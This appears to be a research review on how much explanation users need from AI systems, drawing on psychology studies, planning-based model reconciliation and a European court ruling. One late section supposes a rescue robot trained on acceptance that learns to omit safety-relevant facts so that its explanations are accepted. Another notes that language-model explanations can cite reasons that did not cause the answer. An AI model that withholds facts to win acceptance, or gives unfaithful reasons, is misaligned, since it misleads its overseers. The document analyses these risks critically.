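Psychological research has found preferences for both simpler and more complex explanations. In Tania Lombrozo's experiments with patients' symptoms, people leaned towards explanations that involved a single disease, though less so when the figures favoured several. Zemla and colleagues, whose work Blom and colleagues summarise, used explanations from sources including Wikipedia and Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people answer questions in plain language. People rated explanations more highly when they were longer and involved more causal mechanisms, possibly because people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

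Lombrozo wrote scenarios about alien diseases so that she could control what participants knew, while the other line of research used ready-made explanations. Those are more realistic, but a longer explanation may also come from someone who knows more, and people gave higher ratings when they thought the explainer was an expert.

Lim and Oppenheimer described the event to be explained with either one detail or three. In both cases, people were more satisfied with more complex explanations, but satisfaction rose faster with complexity when the event had three details. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as what it explains. If so, a commander who watches the robot take a winding route through six rooms might expect more than one sentence about a corridor.

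Johnson and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings, which they call the opponent heuristic theory. It starts from how probability theory evaluates a possible explanation H of some evidence E:

P(H | E) ∝ P(H) × P(E | H)

P(H) is how probable the explanation was before the evidence came in, and P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. People rarely know either number. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people use simplicity as a sign that P(H) is high, since fewer things have to be true, and complexity as a sign that P(E | H) is high, since more causes have more chances to produce each piece of evidence.

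Suppose 4% of patients have a certain illness, which produces all of the observed symptoms half the time. Then 2% of patients have both the illness and the symptoms. Another 2% of patients have two milder illnesses together, which produce the same symptoms 90% of the time, so 1.8% have both illnesses and the symptoms. The single illness is therefore the slightly more probable explanation. If 3% of patients had both milder illnesses, the second figure would rise to 2.7%, and the two illnesses would be the better explanation. How strongly people favour simple explanations can depend on the subject. In Johnson and colleagues' studies, participants favoured them more strongly for physical systems than for social ones, and preferred complex explanations where chance played a part.

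Lombrozo's participants were working out what was wrong with the patient, so each additional disease was one more thing that might not be true. But if the commander trusts the robot, all its corrections are equally certain, and adding another doesn't make the explanation less probable. How well the corrections account for the route still matters, and additional causes can help with that. Lombrozo's results therefore lend little support to giving the fewest corrections, though the planning research doesn't draw this conclusion. The argument for giving the fewest has to be that a longer explanation takes more time and attention.

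However, a preference for detail doesn't prove that an explanation lacked something. Bechlivanidis and colleagues found that people preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details causally irrelevant. Blom and colleagues' participants, by contrast, gave lower ratings to explanations that included common-sense facts, even though the reasoning used those facts. Blom and colleagues leave this difference to further research. Perhaps irrelevant details make an explanation more vivid, while being told that 35 is greater than 25 makes readers feel patronised.

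### How much explanation do users of AI systems want?

Studies of AI systems have also looked at what users want from an explanation. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, worked with eight professionals who examine overnight sleep recordings for arousals, brief disruptions that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. An AI system marked likely arousals and could explain its decisions in more or less detail. Its explanation of a single arousal covered the ten signals that contributed most to the decision, over the minute around the event. For simplicity, the system highlighted only the parts that clearly counted in favour of an arousal.

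The professionals overwhelmingly preferred marks with explanations to marks alone, although the explanations made their work take longer. Seven of the eight were willing to use the system with minor changes or none. They had to decide whether each mark was right, so they needed something to check against the recording. Someone who only wanted the final count of arousals might care less about explanations. The professionals' preference doesn't show how much detail is enough or whether explanations improve such decisions.

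Preferences vary between people as well as between tasks. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) tested explanations in six interactive smart-home scenes. Some explanations gave the cause of what a device had done, and others described what would have had to be different for it to act otherwise. Participants had no strong overall preference between the two, though they generally ranked having no explanation last. Their choices correlated strongly with what they said they liked in an explanation, such as whether it was short or long, offered a solution or gave the reasoning. When they wanted control, a suggestion they could act on or a deeper understanding, they valued the explanations of what would have had to be different.

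Other results favour shorter explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a 2018 experiment by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. People responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger, repeated variables or introduced more separate concepts. The same review reports that a moderate level of detail increased trust when a system had violated people's expectations. A surprised commander may therefore want more than the one correction that makes the route optimal, but fewer than all eight changes to the map.

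## Why can a minimal explanation seem to say too much?

A complete explanation with the fewest items may still include something the person didn't need to hear. The search for it starts from an estimate of what the person believes, treats each fact as separate, and adds items until no other plan looks better. But people work out some facts for themselves, and they often have only one other plan in mind.

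### Facts the person can supply

Sometimes the system underestimates what the person knows. Suppose the robot's route goes through a fire door that the commander's map shows as locked. An hour ago a firefighter radioed the commander that the door was open, but the robot didn't receive the message. The robot therefore treats "the fire door is open" as a necessary item, even though the commander already knows it. The search can't detect this because it relies on the estimated mental model. A system that allows for several possible mental models may include even more items like this.

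The person may also infer one item from another. Suppose the robot takes the stairs because neither of two neighbouring lifts has power, but the commander believes that both work and that either would be quicker. A complete explanation needs an item for each lift, because if the robot corrects only the commander's belief about the north lift, taking the south lift still looks better. But most people who hear that one lift has lost power would at least suspect that the other has too.

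The planning model connects the two facts only if its designer writes in a connection. If the designer instead records one fact, that the power is out, and adds a rule that lifts need power, the explanation needs only one item. The number of items in a minimal explanation therefore depends partly on how the designer describes the building.

However, if the explanation left out the second lift, the commander might conclude that it works. "The lifts have no power" avoids the repetition without implying that the second lift works.

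Watching a robot's plan succeed can also make an item in its explanation unnecessary. If the commander's map shows rubble in a corridor and the robot drives through, the commander can conclude that the rubble isn't there. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could leave out such corrections when explaining a plan it has already carried out. Some participants left them out in the study where people wrote the explanations.

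This works only for items that show the plan was possible. The commander has learned nothing about the routes the robot didn't try, so the robot still has to mention any blockage that rules out a quicker route.

Seeing a plan succeed doesn't always show a person which of their beliefs was wrong. Suppose someone knows that the Fetch robot has to crouch before it moves, but doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm or that tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch. The robot tucks its arm and drives off without a separate crouch. The smallest complete explanation is that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. If the robot leaves this out, the person may work it out, or may decide that the robot never needed to crouch and that tucking its arm was a wasted step.

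### Beating one route or every route

A complete explanation has to make the robot's plan at least as good as every alternative, even if the person asked about only one. Write F for the plan the person named. To answer the question, the robot's plan π must work in the corrected mental model H′ and satisfy

C(π, H′) ≤ C(F, H′)

The usual test compares π with the lowest-cost plan in H′, which can't cost more than the foil F. Any complete explanation therefore also passes the easier test, which compares π only with F. So the smallest explanation for a named foil never has more items than a minimally complete one, and it may have fewer.

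Suppose there are three routes to the stairwell:

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| East corridor | impassable (wall) | 4 minutes |
| Loading bay | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Kitchens | 3 minutes | impassable (rubble) |

The robot takes the east corridor. The two maps differ on two points:

- E: the east corridor is clear.
- K: rubble blocks the kitchens.

With E alone, the robot's route takes 4 minutes on the commander's map, but a route through the kitchens still appears to take 3 minutes. With K alone, the robot's route still runs into a wall. The minimally complete explanation is therefore {E, K}.

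Suppose the commander has never noticed the route through the kitchens and asks why the robot isn't using the loading bay. E is enough to answer, because 4 minutes is less than 7. The next table also shows what is left to explain if the commander has watched the robot pass through the corridor and can infer E.

| Route the commander asks about | Before the robot sets off | After watching it pass through |
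|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | E | nothing |
| Kitchens | E, K | K |
| None in particular | E, K | K |

"Nothing" means only that the commander's map needs no further correction.

If the robot gives only E and the commander later asks about the kitchens, the robot can add K. The commander then hears the same two items, though it takes a second exchange. In many cases the commander will never ask the second question.

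When nobody has named a foil, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the system could estimate a few plans the person is likely to expect and compare its own plan only with those. The estimate has to reflect what people notice. If the robot assumes the commander expects the best route on their map, it will guess the kitchens, the one route this commander has overlooked. Asking "Which way did you expect?" may be quicker than guessing, if the commander has time to answer.

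### How length and new concepts affect readers

Experiments on overload have mostly used explanations of a system's rules rather than corrections to a map. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 100 people for each of six experiments. Participants checked food or medicine recommendations for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each question showed observations about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and participants judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

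The experiments varied how many lines the rules had, how many terms each conclusion had, how often the observed conditions appeared, and how many new concepts the rules used. To introduce a new concept, one rule might define an alien as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and a later rule might specify what to feed a windy alien. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

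| Change to the explanation | Food (seconds) | Medicine (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Writing a concept out in full instead of defining a name for it | −15.3 | −11.8 |

By these estimates, people took 26 to 30 seconds longer to check ten-line rules than two-line rules, and rated the ten-line rules about 1.3 to 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effects of extra terms, and of repetition in the medicine version, are less certain because they could be due to chance after allowing for the number of tests.

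The results for new concepts matter most for minimal explanations. When the rules grew longer, participants could skim for the line that applied. But they needed every new concept to reach the answer, and each one made the explanation slower to use. An explanation may therefore be hard to use even when nothing can be removed from it.

Rewording an explanation can make it easier to use even when nothing can be cut from it. Narayanan and colleagues found that people worked faster when the rules spelled out a concept's meaning each time than when they defined a name for it, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. People also preferred the spelled-out version. Part of the reason may be that a definition adds a line, but the effect seemed larger than that. A robot that defines "Route E4" and then refers to it may save words but make the commander's job harder.

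Greater complexity had little effect on accuracy. In the medicine version, accuracy fell slightly as the rules grew longer and rose slightly with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they analysed only the 452 people who did well enough on the practice questions and took the task seriously. The experiments show that complicated explanations take time and annoy people, but they are weak evidence about how often a hurried commander would make a mistake.

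*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended this research to two more tasks. In one, participants predicted the system's recommendation. In the other, they judged whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation suited the alien. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms did, in all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

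The researchers wrote all these rules by hand to imitate a machine-learning system's output. Lage and colleagues cite a study with a more realistic task, predicting a model's house-price estimates, in which longer explanations made accurate prediction harder. But they also cite two papers that found larger models sometimes easier to interpret.

Both teams mention the psychologist George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a group of smaller ones. "CIAFBINSA" is nine letters, but only three items to someone who recognises the names of three American agencies. Grouping helps people who already know the groups. A concept that the explanation introduces is one more thing to learn, which may be why new concepts slowed participants down so much.

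People will accept longer lists in some settings. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) examined explanations that describe an image classifier's decisions in terms of visual concepts. People struggled to identify the concepts in an image when there were too many, and they preferred explanations with fewer than 32. That limit is far higher than seven, perhaps because people who can see the list and the picture don't have to remember every entry. The figure of 32 is better treated as a rough upper limit for this kind of task than as a target.

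A list well below that limit can still seem to include something irrelevant. Canizales and colleagues compute the smallest sets of concepts whose erasure would change a classifier's output to any other label. For some pictures of ships, one of these sets paired "bay" with "countryside", and the classifier's internal representation pointed away from "countryside". In effect, part of the explanation was that the picture didn't look like countryside. Few people would mention this about a ship, or want to hear it if they had asked why the picture wasn't labelled as an aeroplane.

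### The same explanation can suit one person and not another

Whether people want a full list of causes or a shorter comparison depends on the decision. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, report a survey of 698 people in the United States, carried out in 2022. Each participant read about one AI decision, such as refusing a loan, diagnosing an illness or recommending a film, and then ranked six explanations of it. One listed all the causes. (The survey calls this explanation "complete", but it had nothing to do with making a plan optimal in a mental model.) The others compared the case with something else:

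- what would have had to be different for another outcome;
- the participant's own earlier situation;
- a person who had received the opposite outcome;
- people who had received the same outcome, in a short version and a detailed one.

Overall, participants ranked the full list highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust, even though they found it harder to tell important information from unimportant in the full list than in most of the shorter explanations.

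Participants favoured the full list less for the loan refusal than in other scenarios. Their most popular choices were a statement of what would have led to approval and a comparison with a successful applicant. A refused applicant probably wants to know what to change, and most of a full list doesn't help with that. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with the usual journey did about as well as the full list. For an unwelcome diagnosis, a comparison with a patient who was not at high risk also did about as well.

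Participants' reactions also varied. Those with more education tended to find the full list more understandable. Of the 77 people who commented on comparisons, some disliked any comparison, some objected only to comparisons with other people, and some liked being compared with people similar to them. A named foil can shorten an explanation, but the explanation may still put people off if they dislike the comparison.

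In the written comments, 135 participants named facts about the person that they considered critical or unnecessary. Many thought employment and income obviously mattered for a loan. Others, mainly in the film scenarios, said that facts such as age, gender and marital status were useless or irrelevant, and some of them worried about privacy and profiling. They may have objected less to the length of the explanation than to the system's use of those facts. If the explanation left out age, the system would still use it, and the person wouldn't know to object.

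The survey is limited because none of the participants had really been refused a loan, and the ratings measured perceived rather than actual understanding. Participants also ranked the explanations against one another, so the one they ranked highest could still have been longer than they wanted.

For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 regular Facebook users about the content the platform recommends and found that their wishes conflicted. The users wanted enough information to understand why an unfamiliar post or advertisement had appeared and how Facebook was using their data, but they also wanted explanations to be brief and free of technical language. Some wanted to choose when to see explanations. One participant would have been satisfied to learn that Facebook had suggested a group because it resembled another group they belonged to and shared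 eight members with it. Another asked for an outline, a statement of aims and an executive summary.

Haque and colleagues call this conflict a "duality" and note that the right amount differs from user to user. Repetition probably makes the problem worse. A sentence about one recommended group takes a few seconds to read, but someone who scrolls past a hundred recommendations a day won't want a hundred such sentences. We can't tell from the interviews how much people would read, because most participants had never seen such explanations and had to imagine them. The participants were also young, with nobody over 40.

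### When the law requires a concise explanation

European law limits how far an organisation can rely on the quantity of information it gives to explain some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

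An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to help work out what enforcing that ruling would involve. The expert said the company would have to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

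The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access. Just disclosing a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

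The Court also ruled that the complexity of a system doesn't excuse an organisation from explaining its decisions. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. The explanation is meant to let her give her view of the decision and contest it, so under the ruling its content depends on what she needs to do with it. Neither a bare statement about "equal weight" nor an unexplained formula is enough.

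The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This resembles the explanation that Ahn and colleagues' participants favoured for a refused loan. In an invented example, the company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This explanation compares the refusal with the outcome she wanted and leaves out every factor that would have made no difference.

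Less than two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body to point out people's right to information about credit scoring. The judgment sets no maximum number of items or words, so companies still have to decide what counts as concise. Under the judgment, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or believes that it contains other people's data, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

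## Does an explanation that seems sufficient do its job?

Much of the evidence on whether explanations give too little or too much information consists of *ratings*. People read an explanation and mark on a scale whether it satisfied them or gave enough detail. Perceived sufficiency is one such rating. A *performance* test measures what people can do once they have the explanation, such as predict what the system will do in a new case, catch its mistakes, or make a decision that researchers can score against a known right answer.

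In the collapsed building, the commander rates the explanation by answering "Was that enough?" The commander's performance, however, depends on predicting where the robot will go next, noticing when it mistakes a sheet of glass for an opening, and sending medics only where they can get through. Someone could do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so a claim that an explanation "works" means little unless it names the task. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, argues that anyone proposing a new kind of explanation should state which task it improves and how people would use it.

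### Explanations with nothing in them

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues described *placebic* information, which has the form of a reason but adds nothing. An example is asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". People accepted less informative reasons when the request inconvenienced them little. Langer's group proposed that people examine a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

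Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, looked for a similar effect with an AI system. They asked 189 people to choose when imaginary retirees should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each one. A third saw only that answer. Another third also received a placebic explanation, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The rest received the answer and an "actionable" explanation, for example that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten new cases without help, with a bonus for accuracy.

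| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

The group given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group given placebic ones, and earned larger bonuses than both that group and the group given no explanation. Placebic explanations were no better than none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

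This is good evidence that people can like an unhelpful assistant as much as a helpful one. It is weaker evidence about the explanations, because the satisfaction score averaged three statements and only one mentioned explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent and enjoying collaborating with it. The groups' ratings of separate statements about whether the explanations had helped did not differ significantly, but they were not close enough to count as equal either. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation and, unlike the people in Blom and colleagues' study, had nothing to compare it with.

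The ratings may also partly reflect test scores. Participants filled in the survey after the test had shown them their errors, and those who did well rated the practice and the explanations more highly. Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between placebic explanations and no explanation, though they had also expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more.

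Earlier experiments, which Shymanski and colleagues review, had mixed results on whether people notice when an explanation tells them nothing. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real ones did. But when Nourani and colleagues highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a classifier, meaningful and meaningless highlighting led to different levels of confidence. This may be because anyone can see whether the highlighting covers the object in the picture. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

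### What does a sufficiency rating measure?

If a formal measure could predict which explanations people will find sufficient, designers wouldn't have to ask them. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether such measures match people's judgements of *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have had to be different for a classifier to give another answer. One classifier labelled mushrooms as edible or poisonous, another estimated obesity levels and a third predicted heart disease. Each of the 167 participants judged 12 explanations from a pool of 85, answering five questions about each: whether the classifier's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

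Liedeker and colleagues compared these ratings with seven measures that a program can compute without human ratings. The simplest counts the features that the explanation changes. Across all 85 explanations, this count had almost no correlation with the average of the five ratings. The only significant correlation, 0.31, was with how much closer the altered case lies to real examples of its new class than to examples of any other class. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

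The results differed by subject. For mushrooms, explanations with more and larger changes scored lower on sufficient detail and satisfaction (correlations between −0.38 and −0.64), and Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes in this case. For obesity, several scores rose when the changed features were more varied or covered more of what influenced the classifier, which the researchers interpret as a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlations were significant.

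The direction of these preferences is not certain, because the paper describes a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and doesn't mention reversing it. If the researchers didn't reverse the scores, a low score means approval and the two preferences are swapped. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. Seven measures, three subjects and six scores (the five ratings and their average) give 126 correlations, and about six of those would look significant even if none were real.

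The safer conclusion is that none of the measures predicted people's ratings across subjects, whichever way the scale runs. Combining the measures didn't help much either. On average, the combined models predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time.

A single factor also accounted for 74% of the variation in the five ratings, so explanations that people found plausible, or whose predictions they believed, tended to be rated as detailed enough too. A rating of sufficient detail may therefore reflect little more than agreement with the answer. Liedeker and colleagues didn't test what people could do with the explanations, so their results can't show whether the formal measures or the ratings better predicted usefulness.

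### Longer explanations and confidence

A language model can easily lengthen an explanation, and the extra words can make people more confident without making them better informed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer to a multiple-choice question and estimate the probability that the answer was right. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation.

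People who read the models' default explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the certainty expressed in the explanation's opening matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer.

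The models in the study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old. The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. That left much more room for overestimation than there would be with a model that is right 95% of the time.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict a language model's answers. For example, a participant might see the model's answer to "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation of its original answer. When Hong and Roth gave language models the same task, a justification written after the answer helped about as much as full step-by-step reasoning, although results from language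 models are weak evidence about people.

The effect on confidence is less clear. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found no evidence that they substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested people checking factual claims and found them overconfident when they were wrong, with confidence averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those who read a model's explanations were less confident, whether right or wrong, than those who read retrieved passages. Explanations therefore don't always inflate confidence, and their effect may depend on what people would otherwise have read.

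### When candour makes an explanation look worse

Readers may also find an explanation sufficient because they have filled its gaps without noticing. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a *feature-importance* chart, which shows how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. Another was an *individual conditional expectation* plot, which uses a curve for each fact to show how the score would change if only that fact changed.

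The participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When the interviewer asked about something an explanation didn't contain, they rarely noticed it was missing and answered from their own assumptions. For example, all nine used the shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the applicant's current score, which the curves don't show. Seeing several explanations together did not reliably correct such mistakes, and some participants took the additional charts as confirmation.

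Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment and analysed 316 people's responses. Some participants saw only a chart or curves with a brief note on what they showed. Others could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation didn't contain the answer to their question, and why. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that did. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

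| What participants received | Feature-importance chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Explanation and its limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation, its limits and a complementary explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the feature-importance chart, people who had used the chatbot also became more accurate on the answerable questions, rising from 67.6% to 79.2% when the chatbot stated only the limits, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell" indiscriminately.

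Hearing about the limits of the same chart improved people's understanding of it but lowered their ratings of whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, presumably because they now knew what it left out. The complementary explanation brought the rating back up. Xuan and colleagues found no such differences in ratings for the curves, so explaining the limits doesn't always lower ratings.

Where it does, a designer who chose between the first two versions by how detailed they seemed would pick the one that left people mistaken more often. The rescue robot could face the same problem. If it adds "I have not checked whether a stretcher fits", the commander learns something important but may well think the explanation is now incomplete. Measuring the gap and reporting its width would supply the missing information and make the explanation seem complete, but the robot can't always do that.

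### Does not asking mean not needing?

Researchers can also estimate how necessary people find an explanation by observing whether they ask for it or how much they will give up to get it. Participants in the rescue game spent points on explanations, and those in the maze experiments gave up credits. Such choices seem more trustworthy than ratings on a scale. However, Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people may turn down an explanation because they don't want to know what it contains or don't see how it would help.

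In the main experiment, participants acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. An AI system had classified one of two unemployed applicants as low-risk and the other as high-risk. In his preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) set a target of 2,500 participants. Their bonus depended on loan repayment for some participants but not for others.

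*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to choose to see the scores, but also more likely to skip the explanation, especially if they had heard that it might involve race and gender. The difference was about 10 percentage points in one version of the experiment, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, replaced the applicants' race and gender.

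The stakes were small. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, gives the bonuses as $1 for a repaid loan and a fixed 50 cents for everyone else. Even so, some people seem to have avoided the explanation because they suspected what it would show. Participants who learned from it that the AI had penalised non-White or female applicants were more likely to override its recommendation.

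*Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025) also describes a second experiment, in which fairness and profit did not conflict. Participants guessed whether a past applicant, whom the AI had labelled high-risk, had repaid a loan. They stated how much they would pay to learn the main reason for the label. Then they received a free private note saying that the applicant's two-year employment gap had been for an accredited training programme. In the data that shaped the AI's predictions, such gaps usually followed dismissal.

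The note makes the explanation more valuable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the employment gap is the main reason for half of such labels. Before reading the note, a participant thinks the applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, whatever the reason for the label. The participant will guess "defaulted" with or without the explanation, so the explanation can't improve the guess. After reading the note, the participant thinks the chance of repayment is 80% if the gap was the main reason and 30% otherwise. Without the explanation, the overall chance is 55%, so the best guess is "repaid", which is right 55% of the time. With the explanation, the participant can guess "repaid" if the gap was the main reason and "defaulted" otherwise. Those guesses are right 80% and 70% of the time, or 75% on average.

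But the amount people would pay fell by 25.6% after they read the note, while it rose by 23.7% when the experimenters walked participants through the two possibilities. Perhaps the note made people feel they now understood the case, just when the explanation would have helped them most.

A commander's silence therefore doesn't prove that a robot has explained enough. A commander who has just heard that one of the robot's sensors is faulty has a new reason to ask whether the route depended on that sensor, but may not think to do so.

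### Could a system learn to persuade rather than inform?

Suppose a designer trains the rescue robot to give whichever explanation commanders most often accept as sufficient. 90% of them accept "The east corridor is clear", while only 60% accept "The east corridor is clear, but its ceiling is cracked", because the rest want to know more about the ceiling. The robot learns to leave out the crack, so commanders who wrongly believe the ceiling is sound continue to believe it.

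Every statement the robot makes is still true. The rule in model reconciliation that a robot may not add anything false doesn't prevent this, because the robot adds nothing when it leaves a mistaken belief alone. Requiring an explanation that no further true correction can undo doesn't help either, because the route is still the best one for the robot after the commander hears about the ceiling, and only the decision about the medics changes.

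The usual search for the fewest items would also leave out the ceiling, but only because the ceiling doesn't affect the route. Training a system on whether people accept its explanations is more worrying, because it favours leaving out the facts that would make them hesitate.

None of the experiments above trained a system in this way, so the argument is a prediction. Several findings make it plausible. Length can raise confidence without improving accuracy, and stating an explanation's limits can lower its ratings. Chan's loan officers are the clearest example. His registered plan included one explanation that gave only financial reasons for the high-risk label and another that added race and gender. Training a system on what officers with a stake in repayment chose to read would favour giving only the financial reasons. The applicants, who are harmed by the omission, would give no feedback.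 The Harvard Business School AI Institute also mentions research in which AI systems tried to persuade professionals who were checking their output to accept it.

However, an explanation also fails if nobody reads or accepts it. More than half of Chan's participants skipped the explanation when they had a choice, so even an honest one could not inform them. A commander who finds the robot's reasons inadequate may call off a well-founded search. People's dissatisfaction can also point to a real fault, as when a reader of the fog forecast in Blom and colleagues' study complained that its facts led to no conclusion. Ratings can also agree with performance. Xuan and colleagues' participants found the chatbot more useful when it supplied a complementary explanation, and they also learned the most from that version.

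This reply shows that acceptance matters, but not that a system should maximise it. Satisfaction is also weaker evidence than a specific complaint, because someone who asks for a missing step has noticed a gap, while a satisfied person may not know about one. Participants who saw only the feature-importance chart, for example, missed its limits more than 70% of the time. A designer could discard explanations that fail a performance test and use ratings to choose among the rest, but the test has to cover the right decision. If commanders only have to predict the robot's route, the explanation that omits the ceiling will pass.

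### A short explanation can give the wrong reason

Shortening an explanation doesn't improve it if the reasons it gives didn't cause the behaviour. If a lending system lowered a woman's score because of her gender but gave her income as the reason, a shorter explanation would still be false. A planner that uses model reconciliation takes its explanation from the same model that produced the plan. A language model instead generates its explanation as further text, and Hong and Roth cite research showing that this text can be disconnected from the process that produced the answer.

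Hong and Roth ask whether an explanation that isn't strictly faithful to the model's decision process can still help people predict the model's answers. An explanation that cites income for a decision that depended on gender may help if income and gender usually go together in the cases people see. A prediction test can expose the false reason only if it includes the right cases, such as two applicants with the same income but different genders. If the test varies only income, the explanation may pass. In Hong and Roth's own experiments, too, how much the explanations helped depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the original questions.

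## How can a system adjust an explanation to what a person regards as necessary?

People differ in which of the true reasons for a system's behaviour they need to hear. A search for the explanation with the fewest items accounts for this only through its estimate of what the person believes. A designer can also have the system give some items more weight than others, learn from people's reactions which steps still puzzle them, allow for uncertainty in its estimate of what the person believes, or let the person guide the explanation. These methods need different kinds of information about the person, and researchers have tested some of them only on simulated people.

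### Weighting the items

The smallest change is for the designer to give each correction its own cost. The program then tries candidates in order of total cost instead of length, so the first one to pass the completeness test is the one with the lowest total cost.

In the Fetch example, the person doesn't know three facts: moving requires a tucked arm (A), moving requires crouching (B), and tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch (C). Four combinations of these facts justify the robot's plan. Suppose, for illustration, that A costs 3 and B and C cost 1 each.

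| Complete explanation | Total with equal costs | Total with the illustrative costs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| A, C | 2 | 4 |
| B, C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 3 | 5 |

The lowest-cost explanation changes from {A} to {B, C}, as it does whenever A costs more than B and C together. Costs like these might suit someone who can easily picture a robot crouching but doesn't know what a "tucked" arm looks like.

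A designer might prefer to set one cost for each kind of item. People in Zahedi and colleagues' study preferred explanations about the effects of actions, so effects could cost less than preconditions. This would change nothing in the Fetch example because A and B are both preconditions and would cost the same. {B, C} would always cost more than {A} by the cost of C.

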